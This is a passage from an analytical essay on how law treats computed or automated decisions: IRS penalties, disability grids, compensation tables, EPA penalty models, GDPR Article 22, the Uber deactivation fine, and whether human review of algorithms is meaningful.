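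The U.S. Tax Court has not adopted this approach. In *Piper Trucking & Leasing v. Commissioner* (2023), an IRS program that matches wage reports had produced a penalty for failing to file wage statements out of *intentional* disregard. Intentional disregard seems even less a matter of arithmetic than negligence. The court still held that the penalty was automatically calculated and needed no supervisor's approval, according to Parker Tax Publishing's *No Supervisory Approval Needed for Assessment of Penalties Under Sec. 6721(e)* (2023). On this reading, the exemption from approval depends on how the IRS arrived at a penalty, regardless of the conduct it punishes.

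### The amendment in Congress

Congress has not adopted the Advocate's proposal to remove negligence from the exemption, and neither of the two most closely related bills appears to include it. In March 2024 the Treasury proposed the opposite, a definitive exemption for negligence and every other penalty in the same section of the Code.

The *Fair and Accountable IRS Reviews Act*, which the U.S. House of Representatives passed on December 1, 2025, would require a supervisor to approve a penalty before the IRS sends the taxpayer anything in writing about it. It would not change the exemption for computed penalties. The bill would not help the man with the missing bank interest, because no individual made a decision that a supervisor could approve.

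The Senate has put its version into a package of 65 IRS reforms. The Finance Committee approved the package 26 to 1, and the full Senate then passed it unanimously, according to Wyden (2026) in *Senate passes Taxpayer Assistance and Service Act*. The House had not yet acted on October 2, according to Erb (2026) in *IRS Reform Bill Clears Senate Without Objection, Waits For House*. A month later, Legal 500's *Lawmakers Preserve IRS Funding Ahead Of December Deadline* (2026) still listed IRS reform among the measures Congress might take up by the end of the year, possibly as part of the funding bill due by December 11.

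Under the Senate's bill, a supervisor or the IRS's Office of Servicewide Penalties would have to approve a penalty before the taxpayer receives a notice that he can appeal, according to the summary in the Senate Finance Committee's *Taxpayer Assistance and Service Act*. The provision on tax credit bans comes close to the Advocate's principle. The IRS can ban people from claiming certain credits, including the Earned Income Tax Credit for low-paid workers, for two years if they recklessly or intentionally disregarded the rules, and for ten if they committed fraud. The Senate Finance Committee's *Chairman's Mark of the Tax Admin and Service Act* would require a supervisor to approve these bans even when a computer has calculated them. The IRS's own manual already requires this, but IRS staff do not always comply, according to the committee's summary.

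Both the bans and the negligence penalty depend on a taxpayer's state of mind, so a consistent principle would cover both. The most likely reason they are treated differently is that a ban can cost a family a credit worth thousands of dollars even in years when the family fully qualifies for it, while many computed negligence penalties are small.

### The disability tables

Social Security has divided the work differently since 1978. A person who can no longer do her old job does not qualify for disability benefits if she could do other work that exists in the national economy. Officials used to rely on vocational experts to say in each case whether such jobs existed, and similar claimants got different answers. The Social Security Administration then adopted the medical-vocational guidelines, or "grid", to make decisions more consistent and efficient, as *Heckler v. Campbell and the Grid*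 (2021) explains.

An official first makes four findings about the claimant: how much physical work she can still do, her age, her education and her work experience. The line of the table that matches these findings gives the result, "disabled" or "not disabled". A program could look up the result faster than a clerk, but a person still has to make the findings.

Carmen Campbell, a hotel maid, applied for benefits because of a bad back and high blood pressure, according to the Social Security Administration's *SSR 83-46c* (1983). An administrative law judge, who decides appeals within the agency, found that she couldn't go back to her old job but could still do "light work". She was 52, and the agency's table gave "not disabled" for someone of that age with limited schooling and no skilled experience, though it would have given "disabled" at 55 with the same findings.

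A federal appeals court ruled for Campbell because the agency had not named any particular jobs, so she had had no chance to show that she couldn't do them. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling in *Heckler v. Campbell* (1983). The law entitled her to an individual decision on the evidence, but the agency could still settle some classes of issue by a general rule. The agency had to assess individually what Campbell could lift, but whether the economy contained jobs for people with her characteristics had the same answer for all of them, so the agency did not have to prove it again at each hearing.

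The Court's division differs slightly from the one between arithmetic and judgement, because estimating how many employers would hire a 52-year-old with little schooling and a bad back takes a good deal of judgement. The agency exercised that judgement once, for everybody, in a public rulemaking. This is probably the best argument for the tables, because a claimant can read the rule, a court can review it, and two claimants with the same findings get the same result.

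Officials and courts also enforce limits on the tables. The tables measure strength, and many disabilities have little to do with strength. According to Mass Legal Services' summary, *Burgos Lopez V. Heckler*, the court held that pain can be serious enough that the agency cannot simply read a result from the tables and must analyse the claimant's combined impairments individually. Under the agency's regulations, officials must also not apply the age bands mechanically to someone within a few months of the next band.

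The result from a table like this depends heavily on the findings that go into it. If the judge was wrong that Campbell could do light work, his mistake led directly to a denial, because applying the table left no further room for doubt. Justice Thurgood Marshall agreed with the majority that the agency could use the tables, but he dissented in part because he thought the judge had not asked Campbell enough about what she could do.

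### An award from a table, then a hearing

The September 11th Victim Compensation Fund used computed figures for a more sensitive task, compensating people injured in the 2001 attacks and the families of the dead. Congress created the fund eleven days after the attacks, and those who accepted payment gave up the right to sue the airlines. Kenneth Feinberg, the lawyer who ran it as special master, had to value several thousand lives, and the statute required him to consider each claimant's economic loss and individual circumstances.

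His office published tables of presumed awards, so that a family could estimate its own before applying. The calculation for a death went roughly as follows:

- Take the victim's recent income and project it over the rest of a normal working life, allowing for raises, taxes and the risk of unemployment.
- Subtract what the victim would have spent on himself, and convert the rest to a present value.
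- Add $250,000 for pain and suffering, plus $100,000 for a spouse and for each dependant.
- Subtract life insurance, pensions and similar payments that the family received because of the death.

A widow with two children would get $550,000 under the third step. If the presumed economic loss was $1.5 million and she had received $600,000 in life insurance, the award would be $1.45 million. (The loss and the insurance are invented.)

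A family could then have the fund compute the presumed award and either accept the figure or ask for a hearing, or go straight to a hearing. At a hearing, the family could present what the tables left out, such as a promotion about to take effect or a child who needed lifelong care. Feinberg personally presided over more than 900 of about 1,600 hearings. Around 97 percent of the families of the dead took part in the fund, and awards for a death ranged from $250,000 to about $7.1 million.

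A family that asked for a hearing after receiving a computed figure was technically using review on request. But the figure was an offer, and nothing became final until the family had accepted it or had its hearing, whereas someone who ignores a computed penalty owes the money. The fund's safeguard against error at the last stage was weak, however, because Congress did not allow any court to review the final award.

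The arithmetic depended on some large choices. The tables stopped at the 98th percentile of income, and families of highly paid employees of the bond-trading firm Cantor Fitzgerald sued, arguing that this and other features of the method in effect capped their awards. A federal judge and then an appeals court upheld Feinberg's regulations in 2003. Women also have shorter working lives than men in standard statistics, which would have lowered the awards for women who died, so Feinberg used the male figures for everybody. Both choices were defensible, but an official who only looked up an award in the finished tables would not have had to think about either. Feinberg himself came to doubt the whole approach and later wrote that any similar fund should pay the same amount for every death.

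The settlement after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill replaced a judgement entirely with a formula. In 2012 the oil company BP agreed to compensate businesses along the Gulf of Mexico. Many could prove that the spill had caused their losses by showing that their revenue had fallen and recovered in a set pattern. BP later protested that businesses were collecting money for losses unrelated to the oil, but a federal appeals court held it to the agreement in 2014. Having a person decide the cause of each loss would have taken years, and the parties had knowingly accepted some undeserved payments in exchange for speed.

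### What a polluter gained by waiting

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has used a computer model called BEN since the 1980s to work out how much a company gained by breaking pollution rules. A company that installs a required treatment plant two years late has the use of the money for it in the meantime. A penalty smaller than the gain would leave the company better off than competitors that obeyed the law.

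Take a company that buys $1,000,000 of equipment two years late and could earn 8 percent a year on its money. On the day it should have bought the equipment, it needed to set aside only $1,000,000 ÷ 1.08², or about $857,339, to be able to pay two years later. Delay therefore saved it about $142,661 in the money of that day. Two years' growth at 8 percent turns this into $166,400. The shorter route gives the same answer:

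gain = $1,000,000 × (1.08² − 1) = $166,400

This leaves out much of what BEN includes. It ignores taxes and depreciation. It assumes that the price of the equipment stayed the same, that running it would have cost nothing, that the company will never have to replace it, and that the company pays the penalty on the day the delay ends. Changing one assumption at a time shows how much they matter:

| Version of the example | Company's gain |
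|---|---|
| As above, at 8 percent | $166,400 |
| At 5 percent | $102,500 |
| At 12 percent | $254,400 |
| Equipment price rises 3 percent a year | $105,500 |
| Company also avoids $50,000 in running costs at the end of each year | $270,400 |
| Company pays the penalty three years after the delay ends | $209,600 |

The multiplication is easy, but someone first has to decide which equipment the law required, when the violation began, and what return the company could have earned. Engineers and economists disagree about all three, and a difference of a few percentage points in the rate of return can more than double the result.

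The gain is also only part of a penalty. Under the Clean Water Act, a judge considers the seriousness of the violation, the company's history, its good-faith efforts to comply, the penalty's effect on its business, and anything else that justice requires. EPA officials weigh similar factors when they negotiate, and they add an amount for the gravity of the offence to BEN's figure. BEN's calculation does not cover whether a leak was an accident or the result of years of neglect.

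Companies have rarely succeeded in challenging the idea behind the calculation. Courts have repeatedly said that a reasonable approximation of the gain is enough, because nobody can reconstruct exactly what a company would have done with the money. They are more open to arguments about the inputs. EPA designed BEN for settlements, and if a case goes to trial, an expert witness normally has to present and defend a calculation of the company's gain. The other side can then bring its own expert to argue for a different rate or a cheaper way to comply. In 1997, a federal judge in Virginia found that the meat producer Smithfield Foods had gained about $4.2 million by polluting a river, and fined it $12.6 million. An appeals court upheld nearly all of the ruling.

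Judges have also departed from the model's method. A Pennsylvania dairy that had overloaded the local sewage works argued that its gain was limited to the cost of the equipment it had put off buying. The trial judge reasoned that the dairy could have complied by processing less milk, so he measured its gain as the profit on the extra milk, about $2 million. He set the penalty at twice that amount, and the appeals court upheld it in 1998.

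But a judge can't skip the calculation just because it is difficult. After an oil spill at a Citgo refinery in Louisiana, the trial court set a penalty of $6 million without calculating how much the company had saved. An appeals court sent the case back in 2013, and the new penalty was $81 million. This may be the strongest evidence for splitting the work, because having to do the arithmetic changed the result. The judge who relied on a general sense of the case had apparently been far too lenient.

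### Two statutory lines, in Germany and China

Germany's Administrative Procedure Act includes a version of this split. Since 2017, section 35a has allowed an authority to issue an administrative act entirely by automatic means if another legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor a "margin of appreciation". *Discretion* is a choice the law leaves to the authority about what to do once the facts are clear, such as whether to close a restaurant or only warn its owner. A *margin of appreciation* is an area of assessment that the courts largely leave to officials, such as the marking of a state examination. Public broadcasters, for example, may send out household licence fee notices automatically on these terms.

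Another section of the act requires an authority that uses automatic systems to consider relevant facts from the person concerned that the automatic procedure would not pick up. German tax law does this through a free-text field on the return. A taxpayer only has to write a paragraph of explanation there, and an official must look at the case before the assessment. An American taxpayer gets the same attention only after receiving a proposed penalty and responding to it.

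The German line still leaves some judgements open to automation. Many statutes use vague terms that courts interpret for themselves, with no margin left to the authority. A well-known example is whether a trader is "reliable" enough to stay in business. Answering this takes judgement, but German doctrine treats the question as having one right answer, which a court can check in full. On their wording alone, the two conditions in section 35a would not stop the legislature from letting a computer decide it, although German lawyers mostly think that software is unsuited to such terms.

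China requires a check earlier, before a penalty is imposed. Article 41 of its Administrative Penalty Law, in the version in force since July 2021, covers cameras and other monitoring equipment. The agency must review whether each record of a violation is true, clear, complete and accurate, and it may not base a penalty on a record that it has not reviewed or that has failed the review. It must also tell the person promptly about the violation and make it easy for them to look up the record and respond.

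The duty to tell people promptly addresses an old grievance. In 2005 Du Baoliang, a vegetable seller in Beijing, discovered that a camera had recorded him breaking the same traffic rule at the same place 105 times in less than a year. Nobody had told him, and he faced fines of 10,500 yuan. The records may all have been accurate, but a prompt notice after the first violation would probably have prevented most of the others.

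Article 41 requires the agency to check the evidence, but it does not require anyone to consider the driver's reasons at that stage. They become relevant under Article 33, which rules out a penalty if the driver can prove that he was not at fault, unless another law provides otherwise. The driver therefore has to raise the question of fault himself. Article 41 also requires "the agency" to review the records, but it does not specify that a person must do it. An agency that used one program to check the output of another might claim to have complied, although that would defeat much of the purpose of the review.

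### Judgement inside the rules

All of these designs depend on knowing in advance which parts of a decision are mechanical. *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* (2013), an experiment by Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog and colleagues, gives reason to doubt that this is possible. They recorded a car's speed during a commute of about an hour and asked 52 programmers, working separately, to write software that would issue speeding tickets. A speed limit is about as mechanical as a law can be, and all the programmers had the same data. Their programs issued anything from no tickets to one for every reading above the limit.

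The programmers had to answer questions that the law leaves to police officers, such as whether one mile an hour over the limit is a violation, and whether staying above the limit for ten minutes is one offence or hundreds. An officer at the roadside may answer these differently from one day to the next, but a programmer answers them once for everyone and may not notice doing so. One group worked from a specification that lawyers had reviewed, and its results were closer together but still differed.

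*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (2002), by Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis, describes how computers replaced the officials who had once decided cases involving Dutch student grants and traffic fines. The officials' discretion moved to the people who design the systems and translate the law into code, who never meet a student or a driver. Danielle Citron reported in *Technological Due Process* (2008) that programmers had written more than 900 incorrect rules into Colorado's public benefits system. Many of these rules changed policy that only the legislature or the agency had authority to change.

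Lawmakers can also choose to replace a judgement with a calculation, even when the matter being decided has not changed. German tax offices used to have discretion over whether to charge for a late return. The reform that brought in automatic administrative acts also made the surcharge compulsory in many cases, generally when a return has not been filed within 14 months of the end of the tax year. The surcharge is now 0.25 percent of the outstanding tax for each month, with a minimum of €25 a month, which a computer can easily calculate. An official who would once have let off a first offender now mostly has no power to do so at that stage.

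Congress could do the same with negligence. If it replaced the word with "omitted reported income two years running", the Underreporter program would apply the law exactly as written, and the Advocate's legal objection would disappear. The man who never received the bank's report would still get a bill for $52.80, but he could no longer argue that the IRS had skipped a step. He would have to rely on whatever excuse the new law allowed.

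This weakens the split between arithmetic and judgement as a test of fairness, but the split still helps in deciding who has the authority to replace judgement with a formula. When a legislature does so, it acts in public, and voters and courts can respond. Social Security did something similar when it adopted the disability tables by rulemaking. Congress kept the word "negligence" in the statute, which calls for judgement, but the IRS has replaced that judgement with a formula in its software, with support from a regulation and a memorandum from its lawyers. An agency that wants to compute such a penalty should at least have to ask the legislature to change the offence.

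No formula can account for some facts of a case, because nobody can list them in advance. The September 11 families raised facts at their hearings that no table could have included. A program can let people enter such facts, as the German tax return does with its free-text field, but a person then has to read them.

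## The case for a legal right to human review

German officials read the free-text field because the legislature told them to, and a later legislature could tell them to stop. Pasquale and many other legal scholars don't want human review to depend on a legislature's choice. In their view, anyone seriously affected by a computed decision has a right to a hearing before a person with the power to change it, however accurate the software is. In the United States, the argument began in welfare offices that made little use of computers.

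### Hearings before the money stops

In the late 1960s, New York City could end a family's welfare payments on seven days' notice. The family could object in writing to a senior official, but it could appear in person and call witnesses only after the payments had stopped. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held by five votes to three that the hearing had to take place before the payments ended. A family that lost its welfare by mistake would have nothing to live on while it waited, and would find it harder to fight the case.

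Justice William Brennan's opinion required the city to give a recipient timely notice, reasons and a hearing before it stopped paying. The recipient could appear in person, present evidence, question hostile witnesses and bring a lawyer. The official hearing the case had to be someone who had not taken part in the original decision, and had to give reasons based on the evidence at the hearing. Brennan did not think letters were an adequate substitute for appearing in person, because many recipients could not write well enough and someone writing a letter can't see which points the official cares about.

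Recipients still had to ask for the hearing, so *Goldberg* requires review on request, with the decision suspended once the recipient asks. The taxpayer with the $600 penalty can also ask for a review, but her debt keeps growing while she waits.

Justice Hugo Black warned in dissent that if the government could not stop payments quickly, it would become slower to start them. A company that could not suspend drivers quickly might likewise become pickier about whom it accepts.

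### The Mathews test and a $600 penalty

Six years later, the Court limited *Goldberg*. George Eldridge lost his disability benefits after officials concluded from a questionnaire and medical reports that he was no longer disabled. He could reply in writing, but he would get a hearing only after the payments had ended. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Court allowed this sequence. It reasoned that disability benefits do not depend on poverty, and that doctors' reports are easier to judge on paper than a dispute about someone's honesty. Brennan, now in dissent, pointed out that the Eldridges had lost their home to foreclosure and had also lost their furniture.

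The parties disagreed about how often the agency was wrong. The reversal rate ranged from 3.3 to 58.6 percent, depending on which decisions they counted. The higher figure covered only decisions that people had appealed, so it has the same weakness as the invented tax authority's overturn rate.

That authority is an example of how the three factors in *Mathews* apply to a computed penalty. It issues 1,000,000 penalties, and 22,400 people appeal. Assume each penalty is $600 and an appeal takes a year.

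- **The person's interest.** A taxpayer who wins gets her $600 back, so what she loses by paying first is the use of the money for a year. This is a small loss for most people, though not for all.
- **The risk of error.** If the same people appeal and the reviewers do no better, holding the hearing earlier corrects the same 1,800 errors. It only spares those 1,800 people from paying about $1.1 million in the meantime.
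- **The government's interest.** The authority would have to wait for about $13.4 million. At 7 percent interest, the delay is worth about $940,000, and the taxpayers who lose would pay most of that.

Under the test, the taxpayer has only a weak claim to an earlier hearing, but the authority's reason for refusing one is just as weak. New York had a stronger reason because it could rarely recover money it paid to ineligible families during a dispute.

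Holding a hearing for everyone, whether or not they ask, is harder to justify. At $200 each, a million hearings would cost $200 million. Even if everybody attended and reviewers recognised 60 percent of the wrong penalties, each additional correction would cost about $12,000. No court would order that to save someone $600. But someone who loses his livelihood because of a computed decision could easily lose more than $12,000 in a year, and the same test might well justify a hearing for him.

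### A right that does not depend on accuracy

Coglianese and Lehr argued that under the *Mathews* test, a hearing adds little if the program is accurate enough. The legal scholar Jerry Mashaw objected in 1976 that the test neglects dignity. He argued that people also care about taking part in decisions about their own lives, even when the result would have been the same.

The US Supreme Court gave limited support in *Carey v. Piphus* (1978) to the idea that people have a right to be heard even when the decision against them is correct. Chicago schools had suspended two pupils without a proper hearing. The Court held that the schools had violated the pupils' rights even if the suspensions were justified, but that each pupil should then receive no more than one dollar in damages.

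Anyone who argues from dignity must also explain why the listener has to be human. The usual answer is that an official can be asked to justify the result, be held responsible for it, and notice when a rule does not fit the case. Huq was not persuaded that this supports a general right, and the answer is weak where the official only reads out what is on the screen.

Citron's *Technological Due Process* is largely about how computers can undermine a *Goldberg* hearing. If a benefits program keeps no record of the rules it applied, the agency can't give proper reasons, and the recipient doesn't know what to contest. Citron wanted every system to keep an audit trail, a log of the facts and rules behind each decision. She also wanted agencies to train hearing officers about automation bias and require them to explain in detail how far they had relied on the computer.

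She also argued that courts should apply *Mathews* differently to software, because one hearing can expose a fault that affects thousands of people. The missing offset, for example, overcharged the late taxpayer by $60. Paying an expert $50,000 to examine the code would be absurd if the fault affected only that taxpayer, but if it had overcharged 100,000 people by the same amount, the expert would save them $6 million.

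The Due Process Clauses bind only the government, so *Goldberg* does not protect a worker whom a private company has cut off. In *The Right to Contest AI* (2021), Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban proposed a right to challenge significant decisions by artificial intelligence in the private sector as well. Most American proposals favoured regulating whole systems, and Kaminski and Urban wanted this right in addition. They compared existing rights of this kind by how precisely the law specifies the procedure and whether it also gives people substantive rights.

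Under American credit card law, a cardholder who disputes a charge in writing within 60 days may withhold the disputed amount while the card issuer investigates, and the issuer has at most 90 days to finish. The European right to contest an automated decision is much vaguer. Kaminski and Urban point out that a vague right can cover many different systems but also lets companies work out the details in their own favour.

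### Article 22

The vaguer right is in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, which has applied since 2018. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A fine of any size has legal effects, and losing a job or a loan is normally significant enough to qualify.

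The article allows three exceptions:

- The decision is necessary for a contract between the person and the organisation.
- EU or national law authorises it and includes suitable safeguards.
- The person has given explicit consent.

An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. If a statute authorises the decision, the statute itself must provide the safeguards, as Germany's rules on automatic administrative acts are meant to do.

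Article 22 therefore requires something close to prior approval by default, and allows review on request where an exception applies. The exception for consent would not satisfy Pasquale, who opposes such waivers, and it gives little choice to a driver who must consent before he can work.

European regulators, and since 2023 the EU's Court of Justice, treat the first paragraph as a prohibition that applies even if nobody complains, although the word "right" might suggest that somebody has to invoke it. This matters for people who do not know their rights. In a survey that the Dutch data protection authority published in April 2026, nearly two in five Dutch residents were unaware that they could ask for human intervention (PPC Land, *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, 2026).

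### When a score counts as a decision

A company might try to avoid Article 22 by having software produce a score and an employee sign the letter. The Court of Justice dealt with a version of this in the *SCHUFA* case (C-634/21). SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. After a lender turned her down, a woman asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA declined to disclose the factors and their weights, which it regarded as a trade secret, and argued that the lender had made the decision.

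The Court of Justice ruled on December 7, 2023, that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on the score to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led to a refusal. The Court of Justice was worried about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant would have to question a lender that did not know how the score worked, and SCHUFA, which did, would owe her nothing under Article 22.

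According to a paper from the Eerste Kamer (2025), the Dutch senate, a decision can count as automated if it mainly depends on a score, even when a person makes the final decision.

"Strongly" is hard to apply because the Court set no threshold. A bank that rejects 98 of every 100 applicants with low scores clearly draws strongly on the score, but one that rejects 55 may not. The Court also did not say what to do when reviewers agree with the score because it is usually right. A high rate of agreement could mean that the bank has good software or that its staff accept the scores without thinking.

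### Uber's deactivated drivers

The largest penalty under Article 22 so far concerns Uber drivers who lost access to their work. The ride-hailing company's software monitored how people drove and how passengers rated them. It suspended drivers it flagged for possible fraud, such as taking detours to inflate fares or accepting trips they did not mean to complete. Sterling reported these examples for Reuters in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*.

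In 2020 a French human rights group, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, complained to the French data protection regulator, the CNIL, on behalf of 171 Uber drivers. The case went to the Dutch regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, because Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam. On August 17, 2026, the Dutch regulator fined Uber €824,990,000 after finding that between 2018 and 2022 it had made fully automated decisions about drivers and had not told them enough about this, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*.

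The CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) describes the key finding as a "complete absence of human intervention in the decision-making process". The finding covers temporary deactivations for suspected fraud, and both temporary and permanent deactivations for low ratings. Monique Verdier, the Dutch authority's deputy chair, said a human being should have looked at these decisions first.

Uber disputes part of this. It told Reuters that it had never automated permanent deactivations, and that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and became permanent only after human review. It also called the fine disproportionate, partly because in 2021 it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings. In a statement carried by The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Uber fined nearly $1 billion by Dutch regulators* (2026), Uber said that it had abandoned the policies years ago and that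 drivers now get human reviews and can appeal. The Dutch authority agrees that the violations have stopped.

Uber's own records ought to show whether a person took part in the permanent deactivations. Nobody has published enough figures to judge the complaint that the fine is disproportionate. The figure of 126 drivers covers one year out of five and excludes people whom Uber suspended for suspected fraud, and the Dutch authority has not published a total. The authority based the fine on Uber's 2025 turnover of about €44.5 billion. The fine is about 1.85 percent of that turnover, according to PPC Land, and the legal maximum is 4 percent.

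Even a brief suspension can be costly, which weakens Uber's point. A hypothetical driver who earns €150 a day and loses four days' work loses €600, about as much as the late taxpayer. The taxpayer gets her money back if she wins her appeal, but however quickly a reviewer reinstates the driver, he recovers his lost earnings only if the company compensates him.

Uber has appealed, and the case could take years. It is still contesting the Dutch authority's fines of €10 million from 2023 and €290 million from 2024, which originated with the same French drivers. PPC Land cites a May 2026 analysis that found that close to 40 percent of the value of all announced GDPR fines had been annulled or was under challenge.

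Individual drivers have used Article 22 more directly. On April 14, 2021, an Amsterdam court ordered Uber to restore several drivers' accounts within a week, according to the UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021). Uber had not defended the case, so the judgment provides little guidance on how the law applies when a company presents evidence.

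### Looser rules in Britain, stricter ones for platform work

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but relaxed this part of it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A company may now use software to make significant decisions if it has a "legitimate interest", roughly a business reason that outweighs the effect on the person. Stricter conditions still apply to sensitive data, such as health records. The company must tell people about the decisions and let them contest a decision and obtain a human review. The law firm Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026) points out that Uber's old process would not necessarily have been lawful in Britain either.

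Britain has therefore made review on request the norm, while the EU treats it as an exception. The British act also lets ministers specify by regulation what counts as meaningful human involvement. These regulations could give companies some certainty, but a government could also use them to lower the standard without a new act of Parliament.

The EU's Platform Work Directive (2024) gives people who find work through apps a right to human review, whether they are employees or self-employed drivers and couriers. A human must take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account, and the directive makes no exception for consent or for what a contract requires. The platform must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. If the worker asks for a review, the platform must reply within two weeks. If it has infringed the worker's rights, it must correct the decision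 or pay compensation.

The directive also requires reviewers to have the competence, training and authority to overrule the software, and it forbids the platform to dismiss or discipline them for doing so.

Under these rules, a person would have to decide on each of Uber's suspensions, however brief. This could put passengers at risk. If software detects at three in the morning that someone is probably using a driver's stolen account, the platform needs an employee on duty to suspend it. Large platforms can afford that staffing more easily than small ones.

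The member states had until December 2, 2026, to write the directive into national law. In a country that misses the deadline, a driver generally cannot enforce the directive against a private company, because it binds only governments until they pass a national law. He would have to rely on Article 22 instead.

The Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, may weaken Article 22. It would turn the article from a right into a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. An automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. Writing for the campaign group European Digital Rights, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) objected in *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance* that automation could become lawful simply because a company had built its service around it. Uber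 could have used such a rule to argue that its service depended on instant suspensions.

The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, agreed its position on the data protection part of the package on October 21, 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026). A week later, the European Parliament had not yet adopted its own position, according to The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* (2026). Once it does, the two must negotiate, and the existing article applies until they agree.

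### Token review

Critics of a right to human review often accept that people deserve one but doubt that it will be meaningful, because the cheapest way for a company to comply is to pay somebody to click "approve". In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argued that such rules can do harm by making a bad system look safe and shifting the blame for its mistakes to the reviewer. If he is right, a token reviewer is worse than none, because the affected person wrongly believes that somebody has considered the case.

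In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered the cases of drivers whom Uber had dismissed for alleged fraud. Uber said that employees at a centre in Kraków had reviewed the cases, but the court was not convinced that this review was much more than symbolic. Uber had not shown what qualifications the employees had, and none of the drivers had had a chance to talk to them.

European regulators have long said that a company cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft from the Dutch authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, tries to describe what real involvement looks like. It groups its criteria under the person, the technology, the process and the organisation. Much of the draft can be summarised as four things a reviewer needs, and most of the tests below come from it.

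| The reviewer needs | How it goes wrong | A possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | A manager sees that an alert names the wrong employee but has never learned how to change it | Count how often reviewers overrule the software |
| Information | Software treats an empty address field as suspicious, and the reviewer cannot find out that the address is protected | Check whether reviewers can see more than the software did and can contact the person |
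| Time | Content moderators get a few seconds for each post | Work through sample cases and time them |
| An independent view | A red risk score suggests fraud before the reviewer has read the file | Have reviewers decide some cases before they see the software's result |

Under the draft, reviewers should also broadly understand how the software reaches its results and know how often it is wrong. The draft recommends giving them extra, random cases that the software did not select, so that they cannot assume everyone they review is suspect. The final guidance, which the authority published on July 23, 2025, still requires manageable workloads and "genuine authority to override decisions", according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025).

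Formal authority to overrule a program is easy to grant, but staff may seldom use it. Employment offices in Poland let their staff correct the profile that a program assigned to each jobseeker. But according to the handbook, the system recorded every change, and a trainer warned staff that the ministry would check and ask them to explain their changes. They rarely made any. An inspector would have had to count the corrections to see the problem, because the rules alone suggested that staff were free to overrule the program.

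That count can mislead too. If reviewers overrule 1 percent of results, they may be doing excellent work on software that is wrong 1 percent of the time, or missing nine in ten errors from software that is wrong 10 percent of the time. In the Dutch draft, the figure is only a starting point for investigation.

A better test is for the organisation to slip files with deliberately wrong results into the normal workload and count how many the reviewers catch. If they catch 30 of 50, their detection rate is 60 percent, though with so few files the true rate could plausibly be from about 46 to 74 percent. With 400 planted files, the range would narrow to about 55 to 65 percent. An organisation that found a rate of 10 percent could hardly claim that its review was meaningful.

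Workload is even easier to check. A reviewer who must clear 200 cases in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each, even without breaks. That may be enough time to compare a photograph with a number plate, but it is not enough to call a driver and ask why he took a detour.

These tests work best for mistakes of fact, such as a misplaced comma or a wrong date, because the organisation that plants them knows the right answer. Cases in which the result is correct but unfair are harder to plant, because two good reviewers may disagree about them. Staff may also learn to recognise test files. Reviewers who know that someone is counting their decisions may become more timid, as the Polish ones did, so the Dutch draft advises organisations to explain the monitoring carefully.

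For now, organisations mostly test themselves. The Dutch draft is not a checklist, and the EDPS (2026), the data protection supervisor for the EU's own institutions, has published one for them but says it is not meant for formal assessments of compliance. Article 22 does not entitle a driver to see how many cases his reviewer handled that day or how many planted errors she missed. A court can still hold the lack of such evidence against the company, as the Amsterdam judges did when Uber could not show what its employees in Kraków had contributed.

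## The case for controlling the system instead of the single decision

An organisation that plants wrong results among its reviewers' cases may learn that the reviewers miss most of them. It can then train the reviewers better or give them more time. Supporters of the fourth view would ask why the organisation uses software that needs so much correcting. They regard case-by-case review as a weak safeguard and want an agency to show that a system works before using it.

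### What oversight rules assume

Green (2022) makes the fullest version of this argument in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*. He collected 41 laws, guidance papers, court rulings and manuals on the role people should play when governments use algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions that software makes alone, as Article 22 does. Fourteen stress an official's freedom to overrule the software, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful".

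All of them rely on a person to notice when the software is wrong. Green reads the research as showing that people mostly can't do this, and he thinks the task is unreasonable in any case. Agencies typically buy software because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to catch its mistakes.

That argument works well for a reviewer who sees the same file as the software, but less well for appeals, which can add new facts. Green's main objection to appeals is that people have to ask for help after a decision has already harmed them, and many lack the means or knowledge to do so.

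Green's central example is *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a program that scores how likely a defendant is to be arrested again. The court worried about errors and bias in the scores, so it required a written warning with them and relied on judges' discretion. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this reasoning circular, because judges have no reason to look at a score that may never change a sentence, and if scores may change sentences, the court needed to know whether they were any good.

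Green concludes from this that an agency should improve or stop using any program that officials must often overrule. A promise of human review lets the agency put off that choice. Austria's employment service, for instance, praised the objectivity of an algorithm that sorts jobseekers, but when critics objected, it called the result merely a "second opinion" for staff to review.

### Who gets the blame

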